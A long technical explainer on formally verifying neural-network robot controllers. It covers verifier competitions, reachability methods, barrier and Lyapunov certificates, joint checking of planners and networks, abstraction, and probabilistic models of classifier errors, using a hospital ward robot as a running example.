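Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed test problems to VNN-COMP that illustrate why. They encode 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. Half of the network computes the formula, and the other half gives a positive output whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample is an input that makes the formula true without making the second half's output positive, so one exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was efficient on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently.

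Until recently, many researchers also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. Through encodings like Manino's, the hypothesis implied that the worst-case time for verifying a network grows exponentially with the number of units. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with a proof written in the proof-checking language Lean. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm's exponent grows roughly like n log log n / √(log n), slightly slower than n. Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, although they may still be true. The speedup doesn't carry over to every NP problem, because translating some of them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

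P versus NP remains open, the NP-completeness of network verification does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and verifiers have not become any faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the claim is a plain exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical SAT solvers use. Such a solver records why a combination of choices failed so that it can skip others that would fail for the same reason. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in VNN-COMP, applies the same idea to neural networks.

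### How large a network can the tools check?

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 groups of problems in the competition's main track, which grew to 24 groups in 2026. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters (learned numbers) and five inputs, and the tools get 116 seconds for each property. When researchers first checked these properties, some took days and some never finished. VGGNET-16, at the large end, is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, and its time limits average 20 minutes per problem. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, however, because some VGGNET-16 problems let only one pixel vary.

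The problems closest to robotics can have very narrow requirements. In one group, MetaRoom, the requirement is that a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly in an indoor scene. The movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. The ward robot's camera would move further than that every time the robot rolled over a joint in the floor. Another group uses vision transformers, a type of network common in current robot controllers. The α,β-CROWN team cut these down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because larger ones are too difficult to verify. The reduced networks classify only about 60% of their test images correctly, with just ten categories to choose from.

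Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually reduces its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained several image classifiers this way and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, his most accurate network classified 85.4% of the images correctly. The verifier proved that 60.3% of the images would still be classified correctly if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, and it ran out of time on 14.3%. For changes of up to 8/255, his networks classified about 57% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved this would hold under those changes for about 35%. Ordinary classifiers score above 95% on the same photographs, but without these proofs.

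Verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and award only 10 for a correct one, and some of their test problems contain hidden counterexamples to catch tools that declare a network safe too easily. An AI coding assistant wrote the code for vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months. Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a real network rounds at every step, so a result very close to the limit can be correct in theory and still fail to hold on the robot's computer.

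### Following the robot through time

To prove where a robot will end up, engineers have to check the closed loop, in which the network, the robot's physics and its surroundings affect each other. A proof about one output of a navigation skill isn't enough, because each steering command changes the network's next input.

Set propagation simulates a whole set of starting states at once. The tool takes a set that contains every possible starting state and computes a set that contains every command the network could give. It then uses the equations of motion to compute where the robot could be at the next control step, and repeats the process. If none of the resulting sets touches an obstacle, no run from those starting states can hit one within the simulated period.

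The computed sets have to be larger than the true ones, and the excess can build up quickly. Suppose the ward robot starts up to 1 metre to either side of the corridor's centre line, and at every step its controller corrects half of the offset. After ten steps, the robot is within about a millimetre of the line. A simple tool that stores only ranges would compute an offset between −1 and 1 and a correction between −0.5 and 0.5. Because these ranges don't record that a robot on the left always steers right, the tool would add them and get a new offset between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, it would place the robot up to 58 metres from the centre line.

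Better tools track how the command depends on the state. If the tool calculates that the correction is half the offset, give or take 1 centimetre, the range of possible offsets halves and then grows by 1 centimetre at each step, so it settles at no more than 2 centimetres. This works because the controller shrinks old errors faster than the tool adds new ones. Otherwise, engineers can split the starting set into smaller pieces and check each one separately, but splitting four variables into ten parts each makes 10,000 pieces.

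### Working backwards from a collision

Manganaris and colleagues list Hamilton-Jacobi reachability among the methods relevant to the safety of learned controllers. It starts from the collisions and works backwards to find every state from which one is unavoidable. The method gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if it acts as well as possible and its surroundings act as badly as possible. In a version with separate time steps, the values satisfy

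V(x) = min( m(x), max over actions, min over disturbances, of V(next state) )

where m(x) is the current margin, for example the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. If V(x) is negative, the surroundings can force a violation however the robot acts. To check a trained policy instead of looking for the best possible one, engineers replace the maximum over actions with the action that the policy chooses. They can also use the values while the robot works, as the basis for a run-time guard.

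Engineers usually compute V on a grid that covers all the states. With 100 points per variable, a robot described by its position and heading needs a million grid points. Adding its speed and turning rate makes that 10 billion, and a drone with 12 state variables would need 10^24. This limits the method to about five or six variables. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate V for larger systems, but the approximation must still be verified. Even values computed on a grid contain numerical errors, which engineers need to bound before they can treat the result as a proof.

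### Certificates

To avoid following the robot through time, engineers can look for a certificate, which is a function of the state that lets them prove the requirement by checking only single steps. Errors then can't build up over many steps.

A barrier certificate is a function B that is at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Whenever B is at least 0, it must still be at least 0 after one more step, so the robot stays safe however long it runs. Suppose the robot in the corridor is x metres off the centre line and would touch a wall at 1.2 metres. The function B = 1 − x² works because it is at least 0 for every start within 1 metre of the centre line and equals −0.44 at the wall. Since the controller halves the offset, one step changes B to 1 − x²/4, which is at least 0.75 for any of those starts.

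A Lyapunov function proves that the robot settles at a goal. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. In the corridor, x² is a Lyapunov function for the centre line, because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value.

For real controllers, these functions are hard to find by hand, so researchers train a second neural network as the certificate. They then combine the controller, a model of the robot's motion and the certificate into one network and run an ordinary network verifier on it. VNN-COMP includes a group of these problems, called cersyve, with two to six state variables and a few thousand parameters. The check has to cover the entire permitted region of states, whereas a robustness check covers only inputs close to one image. Another group concerns the stability of a drone that moves in two dimensions. To make the problem easier for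 verifiers, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to the imitation and not directly to the drone.

If the search for a certificate fails, engineers learn nothing about whether the robot is safe, because a different function might have worked.

| Method | Requirements it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
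| Set propagation | Stay safe, or reach a goal, within a fixed time | Errors build up over the steps |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Stay safe, or reach a goal, despite the worst disturbances; some versions have no time limit | The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Barrier certificate | Stay safe forever | Somebody has to find the function |
| Lyapunov function | Eventually settle at a goal and stay there | Somebody has to find the function |

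None of the four directly handles a requirement such as "deliver to both wards again and again", so engineers have to break it into stages and prove something about each. Set propagation can also give a result without a time limit, but only if a later set fits entirely inside an earlier one, so that everything after that repeats.

### Looking for failures first

Verification tools often start with falsification, the search for a counterexample, because finding one ends the work early. For a single network, they usually follow the gradient, changing the input step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. For a closed loop, they simulate runs and move the starting state towards those whose runs had the smallest safety margin.

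In the ARCH-COMP competition, which tests closed loops with neural network controllers, a tool called JuliaReach exposed a faulty aeroplane controller in about two seconds. It started the aeroplane at the highest permitted value of every variable, and the aeroplane left the safe region within seven control steps. JuliaReach follows such a run with set propagation instead of ordinary simulation, so that rounding errors can't produce a false alarm.

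SobolBox, another VNN-COMP entrant, goes further and reports a network as safe if the range of outputs it finds by sampling contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, because the true range may be wider than the sampled one.

### What the closed-loop tools have verified

Four tools took part in ARCH-COMP in 2026, on 12 problems. The table gives a selection of the results that Sasaki and colleagues report.

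| Problem | State variables | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance for 5 seconds | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | All four tools verified it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Robot driving round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 units | Two tools verified it, in 135 and 412 seconds; JuliaReach could not |
| The same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 2 layers of 64 units | All four tools verified it, in 2.3 to 33 seconds |
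| Drone reaching and holding a height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 units | CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not verify it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 units | No tool verified it |

The driving robot is the closest match for the ward robot's navigation skills. Training its controller on sets of states instead of single states cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3, with a network of the same size. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting area into 640 pieces for the controller trained on single states, but only 25 for the one trained on sets.

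The number of state variables doesn't explain the failures. The docking problem has only four, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to its nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the sets it computed grew until they were useless. In another four-variable problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart, making 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA verified it only after each variable's starting range was cut to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the original starting states. JuliaReach could verify the drone only from starting ranges one hundredth as wide as the originals. Because the drone has six uncertain starting values, those ranges cover a trillionth of the original set.

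Assumptions about timing can also reverse a result. Three of the tools verified a controller for a single pendulum, but the fourth, immrax, found a violation. Immrax models the network as reacting continuously, whereas the problem specifies a new command every 0.05 seconds.

Little changed between 2025 and 2026. The organisers used the same problems and hardware, and the returning tools verified essentially the same cases. However, JuliaReach became much faster on several of them, cutting the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

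### The networks that robots run

The ARCH-COMP controllers are small, with at most 1,000 units and 12 inputs each, and the drone controller has about 9,000 parameters. OpenVLA, an open-source robot controller from 2024 that reads a camera image and a written instruction, has about 7 billion parameters. That is roughly 50 times as many as VGGNET-16, the largest network in VNN-COMP, and more than 700,000 times as many as the drone controller. The proofs also cover short periods. The driving robot's proof covers six seconds and 30 decisions, while a five-minute delivery at the same rate would involve 1,500 decisions.

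The ward robot's designers could narrow the gap by giving its navigation skills a few measurements, such as position, heading and the distance to the nearest obstacle, instead of camera images. A small network could then steer the robot, and existing tools might verify a few seconds of its steering at a time.

If the controller needs a camera, engineers can put a second network in front of it that generates images. One VNN-COMP problem does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces an image for the controller. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a wet taxiway if the generator can't produce images of one.

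Small networks can also be hard to verify when explicit rules connect them. An aircraft collision-avoidance problem in ARCH-COMP uses nine networks of 100 units each, and the previous advice to the pilot determines which one runs next. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in way to handle that switching, so their developers wrote special algorithms for it.

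## Can both layers be checked together as one system?

Engineers can check both layers at once by writing the planner's rules, the network's arithmetic and the robot's surroundings into a single model. This can find failures that separate checks miss, such as the ward robot entering an occupied room because its classifier returned "empty". A joint check usually takes far more computation than checking either layer alone, so even the largest ones cover only small networks over a few steps, or robots whose sensor readings take a limited number of values.

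### One state for both layers

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, introduced a model of this kind, called a neural interpreted system. Each agent has a private state, such as its speed or its list of deliveries, and a percept, which is the latest output of its neural network. Explicit rules determine which actions the agent may take, given its private state and percept. The surroundings have their own state, and the whole system's state combines all of these.

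At each step, every agent picks one of its permitted actions, and they all act at once. Their private states and the surroundings change. Each agent's network then reads the new state of the surroundings and produces a new percept.

For the ward robot, the private state would be its location and the percept would be "occupied" or "empty". Its rules would permit "enter" only when the percept is "empty". The model includes states in which the room is occupied but the percept is "empty", which the eight-state model left out.

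The networks in this model take numbers describing the surroundings as input, but the ward robot's classifier takes a camera image, so the robot's engineers would have to add an image generator like the one in the taxiway problem.

### Unrolling the system step by step

The tool checks a requirement over a fixed number of steps by unrolling, which means giving each step its own variables and linking each step to the next with constraints.

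Suppose the ward robot is waiting outside the isolation room while a patient is inside. Let v be the fraction of the patient that the camera can see. A very simple classifier with one ReLU computes s = max(0, v − 0.2) and returns "empty" when s is 0. After an "empty" the robot enters at the next step, and otherwise it waits. At least 30% of the patient is visible at the start, but the patient can move behind a curtain, which changes v by up to 0.2 per step. For two steps, the constraints are:

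- v₀ ≥ 0.3 and s₀ = max(0, v₀ − 0.2)
- the robot enters at step 1 exactly when s₀ = 0
- v₁ is between v₀ − 0.2 and v₀ + 0.2, and s₁ = max(0, v₁ − 0.2)
- if it is still outside, the robot enters at step 2 exactly when s₁ = 0

The tool then adds the violation, "the robot enters", and looks for a solution. It finds none at step 1, because s₀ is at least 0.1. At step 2 it finds v₀ = 0.3 and v₁ = 0.1, which make s₁ equal to 0, so the robot enters while the patient is inside.

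Encoding each ReLU as on or off turns the constraints into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The model can contain only straight-line pieces, so engineers must approximate curved motion with them.

Choices make the program larger. If the patient can do several things, a binary variable for each option lets the solver look for an option that leads to a violation. Requirements about strategies, such as "the robot can reach the pharmacy whatever other people do", make the program larger still. To refute this requirement, the tool must show that people can respond to every choice the robot makes in a way that stops it, so the program contains a separate copy of the next state for each of the robot's choices.

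Akintunde and colleagues tried two encodings. The first puts all the cases into one large program. The second uses a separate program for each combination of cases, so several processors can work on them at once and stop as soon as one finds a violation.

### Why the check needs a time limit

Checking both layers together is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) proved this for a single agent in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*. They showed that a network and its surroundings can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A real number can store the tape because it has endless digits. If the symbols 1, 2, 1 are stored as 0.121, adding 2 and dividing by 10 gives 0.2121, which puts a new symbol at the front. Multiplying by 10 and dropping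 the whole-number part removes it again. Deciding whether the system ever reaches a certain state is then equivalent to deciding whether a computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

The network can be quite small. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) uses one with only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. The three numbers hold the current line of a program and the values of two counters, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The environment only feeds the output back in as the next input. A real robot's computer stores numbers with limited digits, so in principle it has finitely many states, but far too many for a tool to list.

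If the check covers only a limited number of the system's steps, an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may need an enormous amount of computation. Akintunde and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof uses formulas such as "for every a there is a b such that, for every c, this condition holds". Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-hard problem. Each step of the system sets one variable to true or false, and the network evaluates the condition at the end.

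They also proved that the problem is in coNEXPTIME, so whenever the requirement fails, there is evidence of the failure that a computer can check in exponential time. The evidence may be very long because it can include every branch of the system's possible futures.

These two results leave a gap. In 2020 the team pointed out that the problem would be PSPACE-complete if, whenever a violation exists, there is one that starts from a state that can be written with a moderate number of digits. Nobody appears to have settled this since. The 2021 paper gives the same two bounds for a single agent. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti prove that a related time-limited problem is decidable but don't give tighter bounds. The exact complexity is known for one robot that has to stay safe for a fixed number of steps. Finding a violation is then NP-complete,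 as it is for a network on its own.

### The two-aircraft experiment

The 2020 team tested their method on two aircraft, each with its own collision-avoidance system. Every second, each system gives its pilot an instruction such as "do not climb", using one of nine networks selected by the previous instruction. Each network has four inputs, seven hidden layers of 45 units and nine outputs. The pilots are the symbolic part of the model, and explicit rules list the accelerations that comply with each instruction. Each pilot had two options per second in the experiment.

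At the start, the pilot's aircraft is descending at 5 feet per second, the other is climbing at the same rate, and they will be dangerously close horizontally in 25 seconds. The main requirement is that the pilot has a strategy that guarantees more than 100 feet of vertical separation after a given number of seconds, whatever the other pilot does. The table shows how many seconds the single-program encoding took on a desktop computer, with a limit of one hour.

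| Other aircraft's starting height relative to the pilot's own | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 feet below | 0.04 | 0.53 | 303 | Over an hour | Over an hour |
| 10 feet above | 0.08 | 4.17 | 994 | Over an hour | Over an hour |
| 50 feet above | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 3.20 | 9.63 |
| 90 feet above | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 3.40 | 9.22 |

Two pilots with two options each have four combinations per second, which gives 4^5 = 1,024 paths over five seconds. The single program is more compact because it copies the next state only for the pilot's own options and represents the other pilot's options with binary variables. Five steps therefore need 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 copies. All four starting heights need the same number of copies, so some must have taken much longer for another reason.

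The explanation is probably how many of the networks' units the tool can settle in advance. Akintunde and colleagues believe the single program did well from 50 and 90 feet because its bounds were tight, which let the solver quickly rule out a solution. In both cases the aircraft are already moving apart, whereas from 30 feet below, the other aircraft is climbing towards the pilot's own. However, the aircraft are also moving apart in the 10-foot case, which was the slowest of all at three steps. The team notes that the difficulty of such a program is hard to predict.

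Separate programs were sometimes faster, but never got beyond three steps from any starting height. They did much better in the 2021 paper, on a robot crossing a slippery grid of nine cells, two of which are holes. The robot's network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and each move has up to three possible outcomes. Proving that the robot avoids the holes for eight steps took 58 minutes with a single program and about 10 seconds with separate ones. The robot starts from one known cell, so each separate program could calculate the robot's next position exactly, while the single program had to allow for several positions at once.

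Even a completed proof in the aircraft experiment covers at most five of the 25 seconds. The pilot's strategy may depend on facts about the other aircraft that the pilot can't observe, so a finding that a strategy exists may be too optimistic. The solver also accepts constraint violations of up to one millionth, so a result very close to the limit could be wrong.

### Longer checks in 2025

Hosseini and colleagues made this kind of check much faster by using bound propagation to settle as many units as possible before passing the program to the solver. Their agents have recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, but no separate logic layer.

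One test checks how far a spacecraft can tilt when landing in uncertain wind. Its network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. A method from 2019 took more than two hours to check five steps and exceeded the 10,000-second limit at six. The 2025 method took under a minute for five steps and between 7 and 9 minutes for ten. A speedup of about 150 times therefore allowed roughly twice as many steps. The 2025 study also checked groups of up to four agents for nine steps, with two recurrent layers of eight units each, and the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

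They could sometimes remove the time limit, though no method can do this in every case. To prove that the system always stays safe, they look for an invariant, a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. To show that the system might never reach a goal, they look for a loop that avoids the goal, as a model checker does.

For a cart balancing a pole, the method proved in 5 to 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole within each of four angle limits forever. A network with one layer of 32 units was much harder to verify, and two of its four checks timed out. The proofs assume that the cart starts in the centre with the pole upright, and they apply to a version of the physics made of straight-line pieces.

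### Adding probabilities and opponents

The aircraft model treats everything the other pilot might do as equally possible. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford added probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes their neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic games, which are designed for systems such as driverless cars and aircraft controllers. Each player perceives a continuous world through a neural classifier and chooses actions with symbolic rules. The players choose at the same time, and chance can affect what happens next.

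Simultaneous choices can make it useful to act at random. Suppose the ward robot and a cleaning machine reach a double doorway together, and each must pick the left or right side. The robot gets through only if they pick different sides. If the robot always goes left, a machine that also goes left will always block it. If the robot tosses a coin, it gets through half the time whatever the machine does. A check for a strategy that always works would return "no", while solving the game gives the highest probability of getting through that the robot can guarantee, which is one half.

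A classifier has finitely many outputs, so it divides the infinitely many states of the continuous world into regions where its output is the same. An algorithm can then work backwards from the goal and calculate a value for each region. The regions split into smaller pieces as the algorithm calculates further ahead, so long games take a lot of computation. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) covers two players with directly opposed goals. One of its algorithms has the players choose in turn during the calculation, so it doesn't have to solve a simultaneous game at every round. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) covers equilibria in games with a fixed number of steps. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

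These methods can calculate what the logic layer should do, as well as check what it already does. The classifier stays fixed throughout.

### Checking only the states a policy visits

If the robot's model has finitely many states, engineers can run the network on each state and record the action it outputs, instead of encoding the network.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that checks both layers as one system. It starts from a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each outcome of every action in every state. Beginning at the starting state, the tool gets an action from the trained policy, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new state. Because the policy fixes the robot's choices, only chance remains, and the result is a Markov chain. The probabilistic model checker Storm can then calculate, for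 example, the chance of a forbidden entry during a shift.

Fixing the policy can make the model much smaller. If a robot has four actions and each has two possible outcomes, ten steps give 8^10 paths, or about a billion. Under a fixed policy there are 2^10, or 1,024. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) says the tool's main advantage is that it can work without building the full decision process, although the paper's medical example was small enough to check in full. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that Storm can explore only the parts of the chain that matter most for the requirement.

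The size and design of the network hardly matter, because the tool only runs it. The robot on the slippery grid has nine possible inputs, so running its network nine times would give a complete table of its choices. A model checker could then explore nine states instead of up to 3^10 = 59,049 paths, and it wouldn't need a time limit. The planner and the network could also choose the action together, as long as the state includes everything the planner remembers.

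Holding the policy fixed doesn't reduce the number of things that can happen around the robot. If the thirty doors on the hospital map open and shut at random, the model may still have 10.7 billion states, and running a neural network on each would take about four months at a thousandth of a second per state. Engineers also need a probability for every possible change in the surroundings. *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies the tool to maintaining a network of bridges, describes the chain as capturing all of the policy's observable behaviour, but this covers only behaviour in the model. If engineers retrain the policy, they have to build a new chain.

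Gu, Enoiu and colleagues, in *Verifiable and Scalable Mission-Plan Synthesis for Autonomous Agents*, use learning to shrink a model with clocks before checking it. Their method, MCRL, plans the work of driverless trucks in a quarry, where driving and loading times are uncertain. It simulates random runs, rewards those that finish quickly and penalises those that get stuck, and so learns a table that scores each action in each situation. The team puts this table back into the model, where it determines what each truck does, and then model-checks the smaller model to check whether the trucks do their tasks in the right order and meet their deadlines.

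With four vehicles, MCRL took about three minutes, while the team's earlier exhaustive method took more than five hours and ran out of memory with five vehicles. The team tested MCRL with up to six. With too few simulations, MCRL can fail to find a valid plan even when one exists. The check also assumes that the vehicles avoid moving obstacles correctly, so it leaves out part of what a learned driving skill would have to do.

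Even a restricted model can be too large to explore fully. In *Multi-Robot Motion and Task Planning in Automotive Production*, Wete, Greenyer and colleagues (2024) combined a learned scheduler with a formal model of a car factory's robots and sampled runs instead of checking all of them. They found no violations in the sample, which is statistical evidence rather than proof.

### Replacing the network with a table

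The closest recent match for the ward robot is a tool for behaviour trees, which are diagrams of conditions and tasks that a robot works through at every control step. *BehaVerify* (2026) adds neural networks to some of the tree's end points, so one program contains both explicit rules and learned decisions. The tool runs each network on every possible combination of its inputs and records the outputs in the model as a table. The model checker nuXmv then checks the tree, the table and the robot's surroundings together. The result is exact for that network, and the specification can use the same temporal logic as for a tree without networks.

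The table method requires every input to be a whole number within a fixed range. A navigation skill with three measurements of 20 possible values each needs 8,000 runs, which is easy, but six such measurements need 64 million. The method is infeasible for the occupancy classifier, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 versions, a 31-digit number. *BehaVerify* can instead write the network's layers as formulas, which avoids the table but brings back the on/off cases of every unit. The *BehaVerify* experiments use only tables.

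## What does a simplified model save, and what can it hide?

Neither a table nor a layer-by-layer encoding suits the occupancy classifier, so engineers can replace it with something much simpler, such as its error rate. They can also simplify the building and the robot's motion. A check that would have taken months may then take seconds, but the result applies to the real robot only if the simplified model leaves out nothing that matters.

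### Sound abstraction

An abstraction is a simpler model that stands in for a detailed one. A common way to build one is to group the detailed states and treat each group as a single state. The abstraction is sound if every behaviour of the detailed system has a counterpart in the simple model. To ensure this, the simple model must be able to start in any group that contains a detailed starting state, and to move from one group to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. The states in a group must also match on every label that the specification mentions.

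If no behaviour of the simple model breaks a rule, no behaviour of the detailed system breaks it either. This works only for requirements that every behaviour must meet. For example, "some path leads back to the charger" may be true in the simple model and false in the building, because the simple model can contain paths that don't exist in the building.

The hospital map with ten rooms and thirty doors has about 10.7 billion states. Suppose one room is an anteroom, with door 3 leading to the corridor and door 4 to the isolation room. To limit infection, the robot must never move from the anteroom into the isolation room while door 3 is open. The engineers build a simplified model that keeps only the robot's location and whether door 3 is open, which leaves 20 states. Wherever one of the other 29 doors matters, the model allows for it being either open or shut.

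### False alarms and refinement

The model checker now returns a counterexample in which the robot moves from the anteroom into the isolation room while door 3 is open. This is a false alarm. The move is impossible in the detailed model, because an electric lock keeps door 4 shut whenever door 3 is open, but the simple model allows it because it leaves out door 4.

Counterexample-guided refinement deals with false alarms automatically. The tool replays each counterexample on the detailed model, and if the replay succeeds, the fault is real. If it fails, the tool finds the missing fact that would have ruled out the counterexample, adds it to the simple model and checks again. Here it adds door 4, which doubles the model to 40 states, and the rule holds. The proof covers all 10.7 billion states of the detailed model, although the tool never listed them.

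With a finite model, refinement always ends, but in the worst case it rebuilds the detailed model piece by piece. With continuous quantities such as speed, it may never end, so tools stop at a fixed depth and leave some cases undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied refinement to a car that brakes using camera images. They divided the starting states into cells, simulated runs from each cell, and marked a cell unsafe if any run failed. They then tried to prove the remaining cells safe, splitting them where the computed bounds were too loose. With grey images, an earlier tool had left 38% of the states undecided, and the new procedure decided all of them. With colour images, it decided just over 80%.

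An undecided case is hard to interpret. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a study of camera-based steering, describes a network that stayed in its lane in simulated fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it. The verifier's bounds may have been too loose, or the network may fail at a fog density that the simulations didn't cover.

### Treating the classifier's output as arbitrary

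The simplest sound abstraction of the occupancy classifier lets it return either answer at any time. This covers every possible network, so engineers can retrain the classifier without repeating the proof. The checks on the search robot's program treated its sensors this way.

If the model allows the classifier to return any output, a model checker can prove that the ward robot never enters a room unless the classifier has returned "empty". It can't prove that the room is actually empty, because the model allows the classifier to return "empty" every time. It also can't prove that deliveries arrive, because the classifier could always return "occupied".

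A narrower assumption gives a more useful result. Suppose the classifier never misreads an occupied room twice in a row, and the robot enters only after two consecutive "empty" readings. Then the robot can't enter a room that was occupied during both readings. This is a proof, but someone still has to show that the assumption holds for the classifier.

### Measuring how often it is wrong

Engineers can also give each wrong answer a probability. Suppose the classifier reads 2% of occupied rooms as empty in tests, twice the rate in the earlier examples. If the robot enters after one "empty" reading, it has a 36.4% chance (0.98^50) of making no forbidden entry in 50 visits to an occupied room, and therefore a 63.6% chance of making at least one.

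The robot could reduce this risk by taking two photographs and entering only if both look empty. If the errors are independent, both readings are wrong in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of visits, and the chance of a forbidden entry in 50 visits falls to 2.0%.

But the same cause may spoil both photographs. Suppose the patient is hidden under a blanket on 1% of visits, so the classifier misreads every photograph taken then. On the other visits it is wrong about 1% of the time, independently for each photograph. Its overall error rate is still 2%, but both readings are now wrong on about 1% of visits, and the chance of a forbidden entry in 50 visits is 39.8%. The second photograph removes less than half of the risk, rather than nearly all of it as in the independent model.

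The 2% error rate is also an estimate. If it comes from 20 errors in 1,000 photographs, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%. For a robot that takes one photograph per visit, the chance of at least one forbidden entry in 50 visits could then be from about 45% to 79%.

A single error rate can hide differences within one state of the model. The state "robot outside the isolation room" might include places one metre and five metres from the door. If the classifier misses 1% of patients from one metre and 5% from five metres, and three quarters of the test photographs are taken from one metre, the measured miss rate is 2%. A robot that always decides from five metres has a 92% chance of a forbidden entry in 50 visits.

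In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) account for both problems by giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of one number. The ranges cover sampling error and changes in the detector's accuracy with distance inside each state. The model checker then calculates the worst result that the ranges allow. They proved that, with high probability, the model never overstates how safe the system is. In driving-simulator tests of a car's emergency braking system that used the object detector YOLO11, the safety estimates were cautious enough, while those from simpler models were not.

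### Errors that the table leaves out

A table of error rates shows how often the classifier's answers differ from the labels people gave the test photographs. If those people label a room "empty" when a visitor is in its bathroom, but the hospital's rule counts that room as occupied, the classifier can match every label and still lead the robot to break the rule. The fault is in the grounding, the link between the symbol "occupied" and what the sensors register.

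A grounding error can also occur because the room changes after the robot photographs it. Suppose someone walks into the empty isolation room once every twenty minutes on average, and the robot takes ten seconds to reach the door after taking its photograph. Even with a perfect classifier, someone will enter before the robot arrives on about one visit in 120. Over 50 visits, the chance that this happens at least once is about 34%. The model needs a state for the drive to the door, or the result will leave out this risk.

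### TaxiNet on the runway

Boeing has developed an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along the centre line of an airport taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet takes a colour camera image and estimates the aeroplane's distance from the line and its heading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced both the camera and the network with tables of measured errors. They sorted the aeroplane's position into five bands and its heading into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the correct answers. The results for heading were:

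| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws a reading at random from the tables, chooses a turn using explicit rules, and moves the aeroplane according to a simple motion model. The result is a Markov chain, so the probabilistic model checker PRISM can calculate the chance that the aeroplane strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

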